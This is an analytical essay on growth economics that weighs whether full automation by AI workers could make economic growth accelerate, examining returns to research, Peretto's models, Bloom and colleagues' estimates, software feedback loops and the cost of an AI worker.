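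If the elasticity of substitution between production tasks is 1, the share of tasks done by machines equals capital's share of income. That share would have to rise from about one-third today to about three-quarters, a change forecasters could watch for. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the tasks left to people hold back growth more, and automating 76% of all tasks would not be enough for explosive growth.

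### Whether increasing returns add up

Hammond, in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that increasing returns in one part of an economy may disappear in the economy as a whole. If talented people move to New York, the city becomes more productive, but the places they leave suffer, and congestion eventually limits the gains. He also imagines a pizzeria that becomes more productive as it sells more, because it uses its revenue to find better ways of making pizza. At some point people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and the pizzeria's ideas may be of little use to a hamburger restaurant.

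Hammond supports this by quoting the economist Steven Bond-Smith on the "scale effect". In the first models of research-driven growth, such as Romer's, a larger research force makes growth permanently faster. Bond-Smith calls this "an error in aggregation". As he notes, Jones showed in 1995 that it does not fit US data, in which research effort rose without a matching rise in growth.

The quotation does not apply directly to Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which is semi-endogenous. Jones designed such models to remove the effect that Bond-Smith criticises. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a one-time increase in researchers raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Growth accelerates after automation only because the number of AI workers keeps growing faster.

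Their argument also doesn't infer increasing returns in the whole economy from those in single firms. Each firm can have constant returns, as the replication argument implies, while the economy has increasing returns because many firms use the same ideas. The estimate of 0.32 also comes from data on the whole US economy, so it is already lower if researchers who move to New York leave other American cities poorer, or if pizza research does nothing for hamburgers.

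The pizza example does reveal a gap in the replication argument. Duplicating an economy with human workers also doubles the number of people who eat its pizza, whereas adding AI workers doubles production but leaves the number of people unchanged. Each person must then buy twice as much or move on to new products, unless the extra output goes into investment. Investment can absorb a great deal for some time, since firms' demand for machines and AI systems does not level off the way diners' demand for pizza does. If growth depends on a constant supply of new products, however, research must spread over more and more of them. In one family of growth models, this is why growth has stayed steady.

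### Models in which new products absorb the gains

In Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, research can either improve the production of an existing product or create a new one. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has as many researchers as before, so production methods improve no faster. People gain somewhat from having more products to choose from, but this is a one-off gain.

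Alwyn Young proposed an early version in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998). He wanted to explain why research effort in rich countries had risen while growth rates stagnated or fell. He suggested that an increase in the profitability of innovation can lead to a greater variety of solutions to similar problems, an idea he took from the museum curator S. C. Gilfillan.

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these models with the finding of Bloom and colleagues that each product gets harder to improve. In its model, firms gradually run out of ideas for their products and leave the market. New firms replace them and introduce product lines that are easy to improve at first, and the number of firms grows in proportion to the population. Research productivity on existing products can therefore fall while the whole economy grows steadily, so this fall is weaker evidence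 for the semi-endogenous model than it first appears.

*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) is the most direct challenge to the defenders. Davidson suspects that its model contains a hidden knife-edge condition. He dates the paper to 2020, but the *European Economic Review* published it in September 2018. Output in the model rises more than proportionally with the technology that drives growth, which would normally make growth accelerate. But income per person grows at a constant rate for what Peretto calls a "thick set" of parameter values, and the economy returns to that rate after a disturbance.

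Davidson describes the mechanism in terms of the number of firms, N, and the average quality of their technology, Z. Investment in Z has increasing returns, so if N were fixed and the economy invested a constant share of output in Z, output would become infinite at a finite date. But people can also profit by starting new firms. Each new firm raises output for a while but spreads later research more thinly, so Z grows more slowly. Adding firms has diminishing returns, so it does not cause explosive growth itself.

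Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, extend the idea to economies with increasing, constant or decreasing returns to firms' knowledge. When returns are increasing, higher profits attract more new firms, the market share of each firm changes, and the returns to innovation inside a firm end up constant. They reduce the model to one equation for the growth rate of income per person, with a squared term that shows whether returns are increasing. Using data for a panel of countries since the industrial revolution, they find increasing returns. The finding holds only if the model is right, since something else could cause the same pattern.

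If the finding is correct, it weakens Hammond's argument as well as his opponents'. Hammond thinks new firms eliminate increasing returns for the economy as a whole. In Massari and Peretto's model, those returns remain, but the way people invest prevents growth from accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu's more general argument doesn't cover Peretto's economy. To show that increasing returns lead to acceleration, they choose a rule for dividing investment among the inputs. They admit that it may not be the best rule, but argue that they only need some rule that produces acceleration, as long as there are no severe market failures. Peretto's economy has such a market failure, because society could choose investments that make growth accelerate, but people acting for their own profit choose different ones.

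### Davidson's replies to Peretto

Davidson makes three criticisms of Peretto's model as an explanation of past growth. They also affect how much weight the model should get in a forecast about AI.

Davidson suspects that the knife-edge condition is in the fixed cost each firm must pay to produce anything, which Peretto assumes is proportional to Z. When Davidson asked him about it, Peretto confirmed that the model would not produce exponential growth if the cost were proportional to Z^0.9, and thought the same was probably true of Z^1.1. Growiec also considered this a plausible place for the knife-edge, but nobody had worked through the mathematics. Trammell disagrees, writing in a comment under *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that he thinks Peretto's two models avoid the problem.

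The disagreement is partly about which parameters may vary. Within the family of models that Peretto studies, many parameter values give steady growth. If the exponent on the fixed cost can also vary, steady growth seems to require it to be exactly 1. Growiec's theorem implies that such an extension will always exist, so finding one is a weak objection by itself. There may also be a good reason for an exponent of 1. Davidson concedes that any other value might make fixed costs grow to almost all of a firm's costs or shrink to almost nothing. The criticism therefore weakens Peretto's argument only slightly.

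Davidson's second criticism is that Peretto's model makes a ban on new products look astonishingly attractive. In the model, if the government imposed such a ban and the economy invested a constant share of output in better technology, output would become infinite in finite time. This would imply that private incentives to start companies do enormous harm.

Prompted by this criticism, Trammell found that the problem is worse and more widespread. In almost all models of this type, including Peretto's under any parameter values, quickly shrinking the range of products would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. With fewer products, each has more researchers, so production methods improve faster, and the more the range shrinks, the faster the economy grows. People lose little from the smaller range because the models assume that enough of the old products can make up for missing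 new ones. Trammell accepts that moving researchers between products takes time and that nobody can shrink the range towards zero. Even so, the models imply that concentrating research on fewer products would be extremely valuable, and he finds it implausible that every country and firm has missed this opportunity.

The prediction of infinite output is not by itself a good reason to reject Peretto's model, because Peretto can reply, as Davidson does in defending models of explosive growth, that every growth model applies only within limits. The size of the finite gains is a better reason. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, permanently reducing the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in consumption under standard assumptions.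 "Schumpeterian" refers to models in which firms compete by innovating. A return to early modern variety is still far outside modern experience, but the result is finite, and it is hard to believe.

The result also depends on the assumption that more of the same can replace variety. Hammond's pizza example suggests otherwise, because people who are sick of pizza will not accept extra pizza in place of hamburgers. Trammell considers a model with preferences of this kind in the comments under his post. As people get tired of existing products, they value additional variety more and more, so the contribution of new products to measured output keeps growing. To keep growth steady, each new product would typically have to start out harder to make than the last, or new products would have to appear more slowly than the population grows. He considers such adjustments somewhat ad hoc and close to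 knife-edge conditions themselves. Assuming such preferences could therefore avoid the strongest objection to these models, but the models might lose the robustness that made them attractive.

Davidson's third criticism is that the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but a few companies dominate many markets, such as search engines, meat packing and chip production. This is the weakest of the three criticisms, because Davidson acknowledges that "firms" in the model may stand for products. A large company can sell thousands of products, so a market with few companies can still offer a lot of variety. He says only that it is unclear whether the number of products grows fast enough.

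Davidson slightly raised his estimate of the chance that growth will stay exponential, which seems reasonable. Peretto shows that market incentives could keep growth steady without anyone setting a parameter to the right value. But the models also imply enormous gains from having fewer products, which is a good reason to doubt that this mechanism explains most of the steadiness of past growth. Trammell's view is similar. His best guess is that technological progress getting harder explains most of the long fall in progress per unit of research effort, but he gives the other models some weight because many growth theorists accept them.

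### What full automation does in these models

Trammell also considers what full automation would do if these models are right, and growth doesn't stay steady in either of his answers. One way to avoid the absurd gains from fewer products is to assume, as Young does, that extra researchers on the same product soon achieve very little. In the extreme case, a production process can improve only so fast, however many people or AI systems work on it. Trammell finds this fairly plausible, since perhaps no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. The Stanford working paper calls severely diminishing returns of this kind empirically questionable.

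Growth would then still accelerate after full automation, but more slowly than in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and output would never become infinite in finite time. Robots build more robots, so output grows exponentially even without new technology. As production processes improve, the robots also multiply faster. Suppose the capital stock, including robots, initially grows by 10% a year and processes improve by 2% a year. If nothing wears out, capital's growth rate also rises by 2% a year relative to its current level, reaching about 12% after ten years and 30% after about 55 years.

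The alternative is to accept that economies have wasted most of their research on too many products. If so, AI researchers could speed up growth enormously by coordinating better, even if they were no more numerous or capable than human researchers were generations ago and could not build anything. Trammell considers this much less plausible.

These models narrow the range of values that lead to acceleration. If extra research never makes technology grow faster and extra variety adds nothing to output, the effective value of r is zero and acceleration requires d to be at least 1. A small share for land would then prevent acceleration, and Hammond's charge of fragility would apply to it. But most of the models give variety some value. Once AI workers can multiply, a larger workforce supports more products, and the gain from that variety adds to the returns to accumulable inputs. If doubling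 the workforce and all other capital raised output by an extra 7% through greater variety, d could fall to about 0.9 before growth stopped accelerating. That margin is smaller than the one Erdil and Besiroglu calculate, but growth would still accelerate over a range of values.

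## What the evidence says about returns to research

Growth in a fully automated economy accelerates if the returns to research, r, exceed 1 − d. Erdil and Besiroglu take their value for r, 0.32, from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study of US data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) had set out the method in a working paper with the same title.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology by total factor productivity, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for private business from 1950 and estimates by the economist Robert Gordon for the 1930s and 1940s. It measures research effort by dividing US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This investment is mostly research and development but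 also includes software, music, books and films.

Research productivity is the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by research effort. In the working paper, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the 2000s while TFP growth fell by a little less than half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, and the United States has to double its research effort that often to keep TFP growing at the same rate.

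### From research productivity to r

We can calculate r from these figures using Bloom and colleagues' idea equation, which assumes that technology A grows at a rate proportional to A^(−β) × S, where S is research effort. Each 1% improvement in technology then lowers research productivity by β percent. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so β is a little over 3. Because S has an exponent of 1, r is 1/β. The working paper's β of 3.4 gives an r of 0.29, and the published β of 3.1 gives 0.32.

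The assumption that progress is proportional to research effort makes little difference to r. If doubling the number of researchers raised the rate of progress by only 41% (an exponent λ of 0.5), the working paper's data would imply an r of about 0.25 instead of 0.29.

The units of technology matter more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, Y = A × K^d, a 1% rise in A raises output by 1% if all other inputs stay the same. The working paper's measure, total factor productivity, has these units. The Bureau counts research and intellectual property as capital and subtracts their contribution, but Bloom and colleagues add it back.

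Many growth models instead measure technology by how much it raises the effectiveness of labour. If labour's exponent is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in that measure raises output by only about 0.67%. An r of 0.32 in those units would count as only 0.21 in the condition r + d > 1, so growth would accelerate only if d were above 0.79, rather than above 0.68.

The measure of research effort raises a similar problem. Dividing spending by wages makes sense if people do the research, but dividing by the price of laboratories and equipment is better if progress depends mainly on those. If skilled wages have risen 2 percentage points a year faster than that price, research effort grew by 6.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and the working paper's r drops from 0.29 to 0.21.

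The estimate of r could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Some productivity growth comes from moving workers and capital to better firms, which requires no new ideas. If this accounts for a quarter of the total, r falls by a quarter. American firms also use foreign ideas, so r would be lower if world research has grown faster than US research. But Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position. In that case, the search for better technology has grown more slowly than total research spending, and r is higher than 0.32.

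If land and other fixed inputs had an exponent of only 0.05, r would need to be only 0.05 for growth to accelerate, so an r of 0.2 would still be enough. But growth would accelerate much more slowly than with an r of 0.32. With d at 0.95 and progress proportional to research effort, output has to grow about 200-fold for the growth rate to double if r is 0.2, compared with about 26-fold if r is 0.32.

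### The spread across industries

The US total could be misleading if research spreads over more and more products, so Bloom and colleagues also study particular industries and firms. The table shows the values of r calculated from their estimates of β. The ranges for crops come from two measures of research effort.

| What improves | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors on a chip | 0.2 | 5 |
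| Publicly traded firms, four measures of growth | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |
| US total factor productivity | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

Computer chips are a famous example of ideas getting harder to find, since doubling the number of transistors every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips have by far the highest r in the table. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, but transistor counts rose by 35% a year, so each doubling made the next only slightly harder. Research productivity fell quickly because research effort grew quickly.

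These values of r can't be used directly in the condition for the whole economy. Doubling the number of transistors on every chip does not double world output, and a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to technology. The variation in r still matters for forecasts, because the effect of AI on growth depends on which kinds of research it automates first.

The estimates for individual firms also vary widely. Among 1,712 firms that reported research spending in two consecutive decades, research productivity rose at 22% but fell steeply on average. The sample includes only decades in which a firm grew, but the average decline is about as steep when Bloom and colleagues include firms with little or no growth. Research productivity also rose for cotton on one of the two measures, and in some areas of cancer research it rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell.

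Better statistical methods can only partly reduce this uncertainty. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho reviewed the available methods, from simple ratios of growth rates to Bayesian estimation. When research effort and technology both grow smoothly, researchers can learn little from the data beyond the ratio of their growth rates. They cannot tell from such data how much a sudden jump in research effort would speed up progress, which is what forecasters of AI-driven growth most need to know.

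### Whether r would drift towards zero

Hammond expects r to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. Since r equals λ/φ, it can fall if researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ, or if new ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate, which raises φ.

The US data show little sign so far of a collapse in returns to research. Research effort rose 23-fold, and technology continued to improve at more than half its earlier rate. But research effort grew by only about 4% a year, so these data are weak evidence about an economy where the number of researchers grows a thousandfold within a few years.

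The initial effect of such a jump would depend more on λ than on r. If λ is 1, a thousand times as many researchers would at first improve technology a thousand times as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress would be 32 times as fast, and if λ is 0.25, less than 6 times as fast. Yet r could be 0.32 in all three cases, if φ were lower in the same proportion as λ. Hammond's concern about crowding is therefore a good reason to expect a smaller initial surge, even if r does not change.

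The effect of a gradual decline in r depends on d. Suppose r starts at 0.32 and halves every time research effort rises another 23-fold. If d is 0.95, acceleration requires r to stay above 0.05, which it does until research effort has risen about 4,400-fold. Hammond would be right that the acceleration eventually ends, but output could grow enormously first. If d is 0.8, r has to stay above 0.2, and the acceleration ends after research effort has risen only about eightfold. His objection is therefore strongest when combined with evidence that land, energy or some other fixed input will become a serious constraint.

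### What additive productivity growth implies for r

Philippon finds that US productivity has risen by similar amounts each year since about 1930. Research effort rose 23-fold over roughly the same period without making the yearly gains any larger, which seems to support a low r.

The idea equation allows two explanations for this. One is that research effort has no effect on the size of the yearly gain, in which case λ and r are both zero. Growth in an automated economy could then accelerate only if d were at least 1.

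The other is that the extra research was needed to stop the yearly gain from shrinking. Growth of 1.5% a year roughly triples productivity over the 73 years or so in which research effort rose 23-fold. If λ is 1, a constant yearly gain implies a φ of about 3.9 and an r of 0.26. Growth would then accelerate after full automation if d were above 0.74. Additive growth over that period is therefore consistent with an r close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate.

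When research effort and productivity both rise steadily, we cannot distinguish between these explanations. Sudden changes in research effort would be more informative. An r of zero also seems too extreme, since it implies that the United States could have kept research at its 1930s level without losing any productivity growth. Philippon's finding is better evidence against forecasting constant percentage growth than for an r of zero.

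### The long-run record

The distant past provides a separate test, because population then rose with output. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people produce more ideas, and that better technology allows the population to grow until income per person returns to subsistence. His model predicts that larger populations grow faster, and the record fits this for most of human history.

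Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. The Old World had the most land and people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density. This comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the exact dates at which world growth rose. However, four regions are a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

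If population is proportional to output, labour is an accumulable input and land is the main fixed one. If land had an exponent of 0.3 in farming societies, growth would have accelerated only if r was above 0.3. The published estimate of 0.32 is just above that threshold, and the working paper's 0.29 is just below it. If growth did accelerate, r was probably at least about 0.3 in those societies, or land's exponent was lower. But farmers and craftsmen made most of the improvements, so their r may be a poor guide to that of modern laboratories or AI systems.

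Semi-endogenous theory also predicts that growth will stop accelerating after the demographic transition, as it did in the leading economies. Erdil and Besiroglu think the theory explains both the early acceleration and the steadiness of recent growth relatively well, though they acknowledge that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get. They add that some economists see institutions, such as property rights, as the more fundamental cause of growth. If those economists are right, adding AI workers may raise growth less than the theory suggests.

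David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) extrapolates the historical acceleration in growth by fitting a model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. The model's median date for explosive growth is 2043. Its only variable is output, so it does not represent the demographic transition separately. The median date is best read as an estimate of when growth would explode if the feedback behind past acceleration resumed. Defenders of explosive growth expect AI to restore that feedback, but the model provides no evidence that AI will do so.

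Extrapolations from hyperbolic models can vary widely depending on which data points are used. In any hyperbolic model of the form dY/dt = k × Y^m, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left until output becomes infinite. In the data from Davidson's 2021 report, growth passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A curve through the first two points does not reach 3% until about 2040, more than a century too late. A curve through the last two reaches 30% around 1950. No single smooth curve of this kind fits all three points, so the case for hyperbolic growth depends on allowing for large random shocks or errors in the data.

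The errors are certainly large. Nobody measured output in 5000 BCE, so researchers often estimate ancient world output by multiplying a rough guess at population by an assumed subsistence income. These estimates are not independent evidence that incomes stayed near subsistence, because that assumption is built into them.

The rival account is that the growth rate rose in steps. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of periods of roughly exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with fast transitions between them. On this view, the higher growth rate after 1800 does not show that growth had been accelerating steadily before then, and it is much weaker evidence about whether r + d was above 1.

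Under the step-change account, explosive growth is still possible, because AI could start another period with a much higher growth rate. In a 2001 model by Hanson, described by Erdil and Besiroglu, output grows by 4.3% a year until machine intelligence is widely used, then by about 40% a year, roughly the rate at which computing improves. But two earlier transitions are a very weak basis for predicting when the next one will come or how large it will be. The long-run record is therefore good evidence that growth rates can change tenfold, but much weaker evidence for any particular value of r.

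### Returns to software research

Recent studies examine AI research, which AI may automate before most other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates r for AI software by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to train a model of a given quality. The ratio equals r if efficiency grows at a steady rate.

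The assumption that efficiency and research effort both triple each year gives an r of 1, about three times the estimate for the whole economy. The total number of employees at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The number of researchers may have grown at a different rate, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input, so the average growth of research effort is uncertain.

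Estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more. For the initial stage of training, one study finds that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest ones. Other studies that Cunningham and his co-authors cite find 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold annual growth, though the last two also cover later stages of training. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply values of r between 0.37 and 2.1.

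An r of 1 is also the threshold above which software progress accelerates by itself. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, and progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1. Estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so a forecast based on software alone is fragile in a way that the forecast for the whole economy is not, because investment in the whole economy also adds machines and workers.

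The estimates of r may also be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. Many algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, so some of the progress that economists credit to research may have depended on growth in computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case in which capabilities are proportional to training computation multiplied by whichever is smaller, computation or algorithmic efficiency. In that case, if computation stops growing, better algorithms soon stop helping.

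The research organisation Forethought estimates a probability of about 50% that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress once AI has automated AI research. Its estimates are about 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for the production of more chips. This ranking makes sense because investment can increase chip production without new ideas. According to a summary of Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the course of a software explosion depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research (r) and the distance to the physical limits of efficiency. If software were already close to those limits, an r above 1 would produce only a short burst of progress.

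### Research sectors that help one another

Progress can accelerate even if no single loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone. Davidson and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that use one another's discoveries, combined with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. For each pair of stocks, such as software and chips, a matrix records the percentage by which a 1% increase in one raises the yearly addition to the other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue plays the same role as the exponent m in dY/dt = k × Y^m. When capital and a single kind of technology are the only stocks, the condition is the same as a loop gain γ above 1.

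For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.3% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips eventually leads to a further 0.7% improvement in chips and 0.3% in software. Either sector would slow down by itself, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1, but together they accelerate. After the first few rounds, each round of improvements is about 5% larger than the one before.

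In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that the model's equations reach infinity at a finite date. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

This result may be compatible with the one-sector model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, even though that model has a loop gain of only 0.48 when machines do a third of production and all of research. The model uses an r of 0.32 for every kind of technology. If AI improves fastest in sectors with much higher returns, such as software and chips, those sectors can accelerate while the average for the economy is still low. The six-year figure also depends on the returns to software research, which are very uncertain, and on progress in software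 and chips continuing to raise the productivity of research elsewhere.

### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and his co-authors also try to measure the feedback in current AI research, where people still do much of the work. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when computation or algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7.

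Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research x percent more productive. With an r of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by x percent too, which adds about 0.065 × x points to the score. The feedback sustains itself if this gain is at least one point, so x has to be at least about 15.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. More recently, Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

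This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table shows what the same method gives for different rates of yearly efficiency growth, if research effort is assumed to triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
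| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate would already exceed the threshold. However, 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Research also requires computation for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

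The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, above the main threshold of 15%. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI has become much more useful to its researchers, but it also means research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher.

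The calculation leaves out the economic feedback loops, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Those loops are slower, but they reduce the gain needed from software research. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still provide most of the money the companies spend.

In a 2026 research note for METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, two of the nine economists describe the calibration as "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems right. The calculation makes it somewhat less likely that acceleration has already begun, but its underlying estimates are too uncertain to predict the next few years.

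Even a strong feedback loop in AI research would not necessarily produce explosive economic growth. AI might get much better at tasks whose results computers can easily check, such as making code run faster, while improving slowly at most other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

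Fast progress in AI is also weak evidence of strong feedback, because companies have been adding chips and staff so quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, AI can progress rapidly without self-amplifying feedback, and such feedback can begin before any acceleration is visible. Experiments inside AI companies would be more informative than the speed of progress. A company could randomly assign research teams a newer or older model, give them the same computing budget, and compare how much each group improves its algorithms.

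## Growth over the next few decades when returns are close to constant

Estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain to show whether r + d would be just above or just below 1 in an automated economy. Which side of 1 it falls on makes an enormous difference to growth in the distant future but a much smaller one over the next twenty years, because growth speeds up or slows down only gradually when returns are close to constant.

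The investment equation shows how gradually. If technology is fixed and nothing wears out, capital that starts growing at a rate g₀ grows after t years at

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + (1 − α) × g₀ × t)

Here α is again the returns to accumulable inputs. The table uses an illustrative case, which assumes that AI has just made labour accumulable and that capital starts growing at 30% a year. It shows only what happens afterwards.

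| α | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 40 years | Capital after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% | 11% | 7% | 31 |
| 0.95 | 26% | 23% | 19% | 190 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 403 |
| 1.05 | 35% | 43% | 75% | 1,253 |

With an α of 0.95, capital is still growing at 23% a year after two decades and has multiplied 190-fold. Output grows at α times the rate of capital, or about 22%. The AK economy is larger, but both are many times their original size. With an α of 0.7, growth slows much more, falling to about half its starting rate within the first eleven years. By year 40, the difference between an α of 0.95 and one of 1.05 is also large.

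When α is below 1, the growth rate halves after 1/((1 − α) × g₀) years. In the example this takes 67 years if α is 0.95 and 11 years if α is 0.7. By then capital has grown to 2^(1/(1−α)) times its original size, which is about a million times for an α of 0.95 and about ten times for an α of 0.7. These multiples don't depend on the starting growth rate, so an economy that starts growing more slowly takes longer to reach them.

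Wear and tear changes the figures only moderately. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year and net growth still starts at 30%, growth after 20 years is 7%, 21%, 30% and 48% for the four values of α. With an α of 0.95, growth now stops in the long run, but only once capital is about a trillion times its original size. As Hammond writes in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, diminishing returns "eventually set in", but at 0.95 they have little effect within the period most forecasts cover.

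Some growth economists have made the general point in work that is not about AI. Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists emphasize long-run outcomes too much and therefore give too much attention to knife-edge assumptions. An article in Finance & Development (2006), a magazine of the International Monetary Fund, makes a similar argument about policy. Governments want to know how to raise growth over some relevant period, and for that purpose a permanent rise in the growth rate is no better than a large enough one-time rise in the level of income.

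Evidence also suggests that ordinary economies adjust slowly. In the neoclassical model, an economy closes a fixed fraction of the gap to its long-run path each year, and this fraction is proportional to 1 − α. In *The Growth of Nations* (Mankiw, Phelps and Romer, 1995), Mankiw calculates that an α of one-third implies 4% a year, which closes half the gap in about 17 years. Most statistical comparisons between countries find about 2% a year, or 35 years to close half the gap, which would fit an α of two-thirds. Mankiw puts α at about 0.8 if it includes the returns to education, and his formula then gives about 58 years. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, considers cross-country comparisons vulnerable to omitted variables and reverse causation, so they are only moderately good evidence for slow adjustment.

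Slightly increasing returns also can't turn today's growth into explosive growth within a few decades. If growth starts at 3% and α is 1.05, it is still only 3.1% after 20 years. For growth to become explosive that soon, it must start out high once AI arrives, and this depends mainly on how many AI workers a given amount of investment can buy.

### The price of an AI worker

In the model by Erdil and Besiroglu with constant returns and fixed technology, long-run growth depends on the saving rate, s, and the cost of one AI worker in dollars, c. Growth is fastest if 70% of savings buys AI workers, in line with labour's exponent of 0.7, and it is then

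g ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

The number 1262 reflects the productivity of the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. With a saving rate of 20%, raising the cost from $15,000 to $150,000 lowers growth from 30% to 6%. At the higher cost, growth would only just reach 30% even if the economy saved all its output.

The formula has no threshold, so a small error in the cost causes only a small error in predicted growth, but nobody knows the cost to within a factor of ten.

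Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculation also contains a mistake. They assume that an H100, the leading data-centre chip in 2023, can perform 4 × 10^15 operations per second, runs at 40% of that speed for three years, and costs $60,000 including electricity. This comes to about 2.5 × 10^18 operations per dollar over the three years. They round this to 2 × 10^18 but treat it as an annual figure. They use an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain, so one chip can run 1.6 AI workers, at a cost of $37,500 each for the three years. With the mistake corrected, growth in the formula is 16% instead of 30%.

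Another simplification makes their estimate too low. They count one AI system as one worker, but the system can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. If the extra hours are equally productive, the cost of doing one person's work falls from $37,500 to about $8,900, and growth rises to 43%.

Erdil and Besiroglu's assumption that equipment wears out slowly is also hard to reconcile with chips that last only three years. In the last column of the table, a third of the AI hardware instead wears out each year, other capital lasts for ever, and investors choose the mix of the two that gives the fastest growth. The saving rate is 20% throughout.

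| Assumption | Cost of an AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth if AI hardware lasts three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's published figure | $15,000 | 30% | 12% |
| Corrected for the three-year mistake | $37,500 | 16% | 2% |
| Corrected, with AI working all week | $8,900 | 43% | 23% |
| Corrected, with ten times as much computation per AI worker | $375,000 | 3% | about 0% |

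The last row uses a high estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices if this estimate is right. They also expect the first AI systems that can replace people to need substantially more computation than a brain, which would raise the cost further. But developers can copy the best system as often as they like, and software may eventually use computation more efficiently than the brain does.

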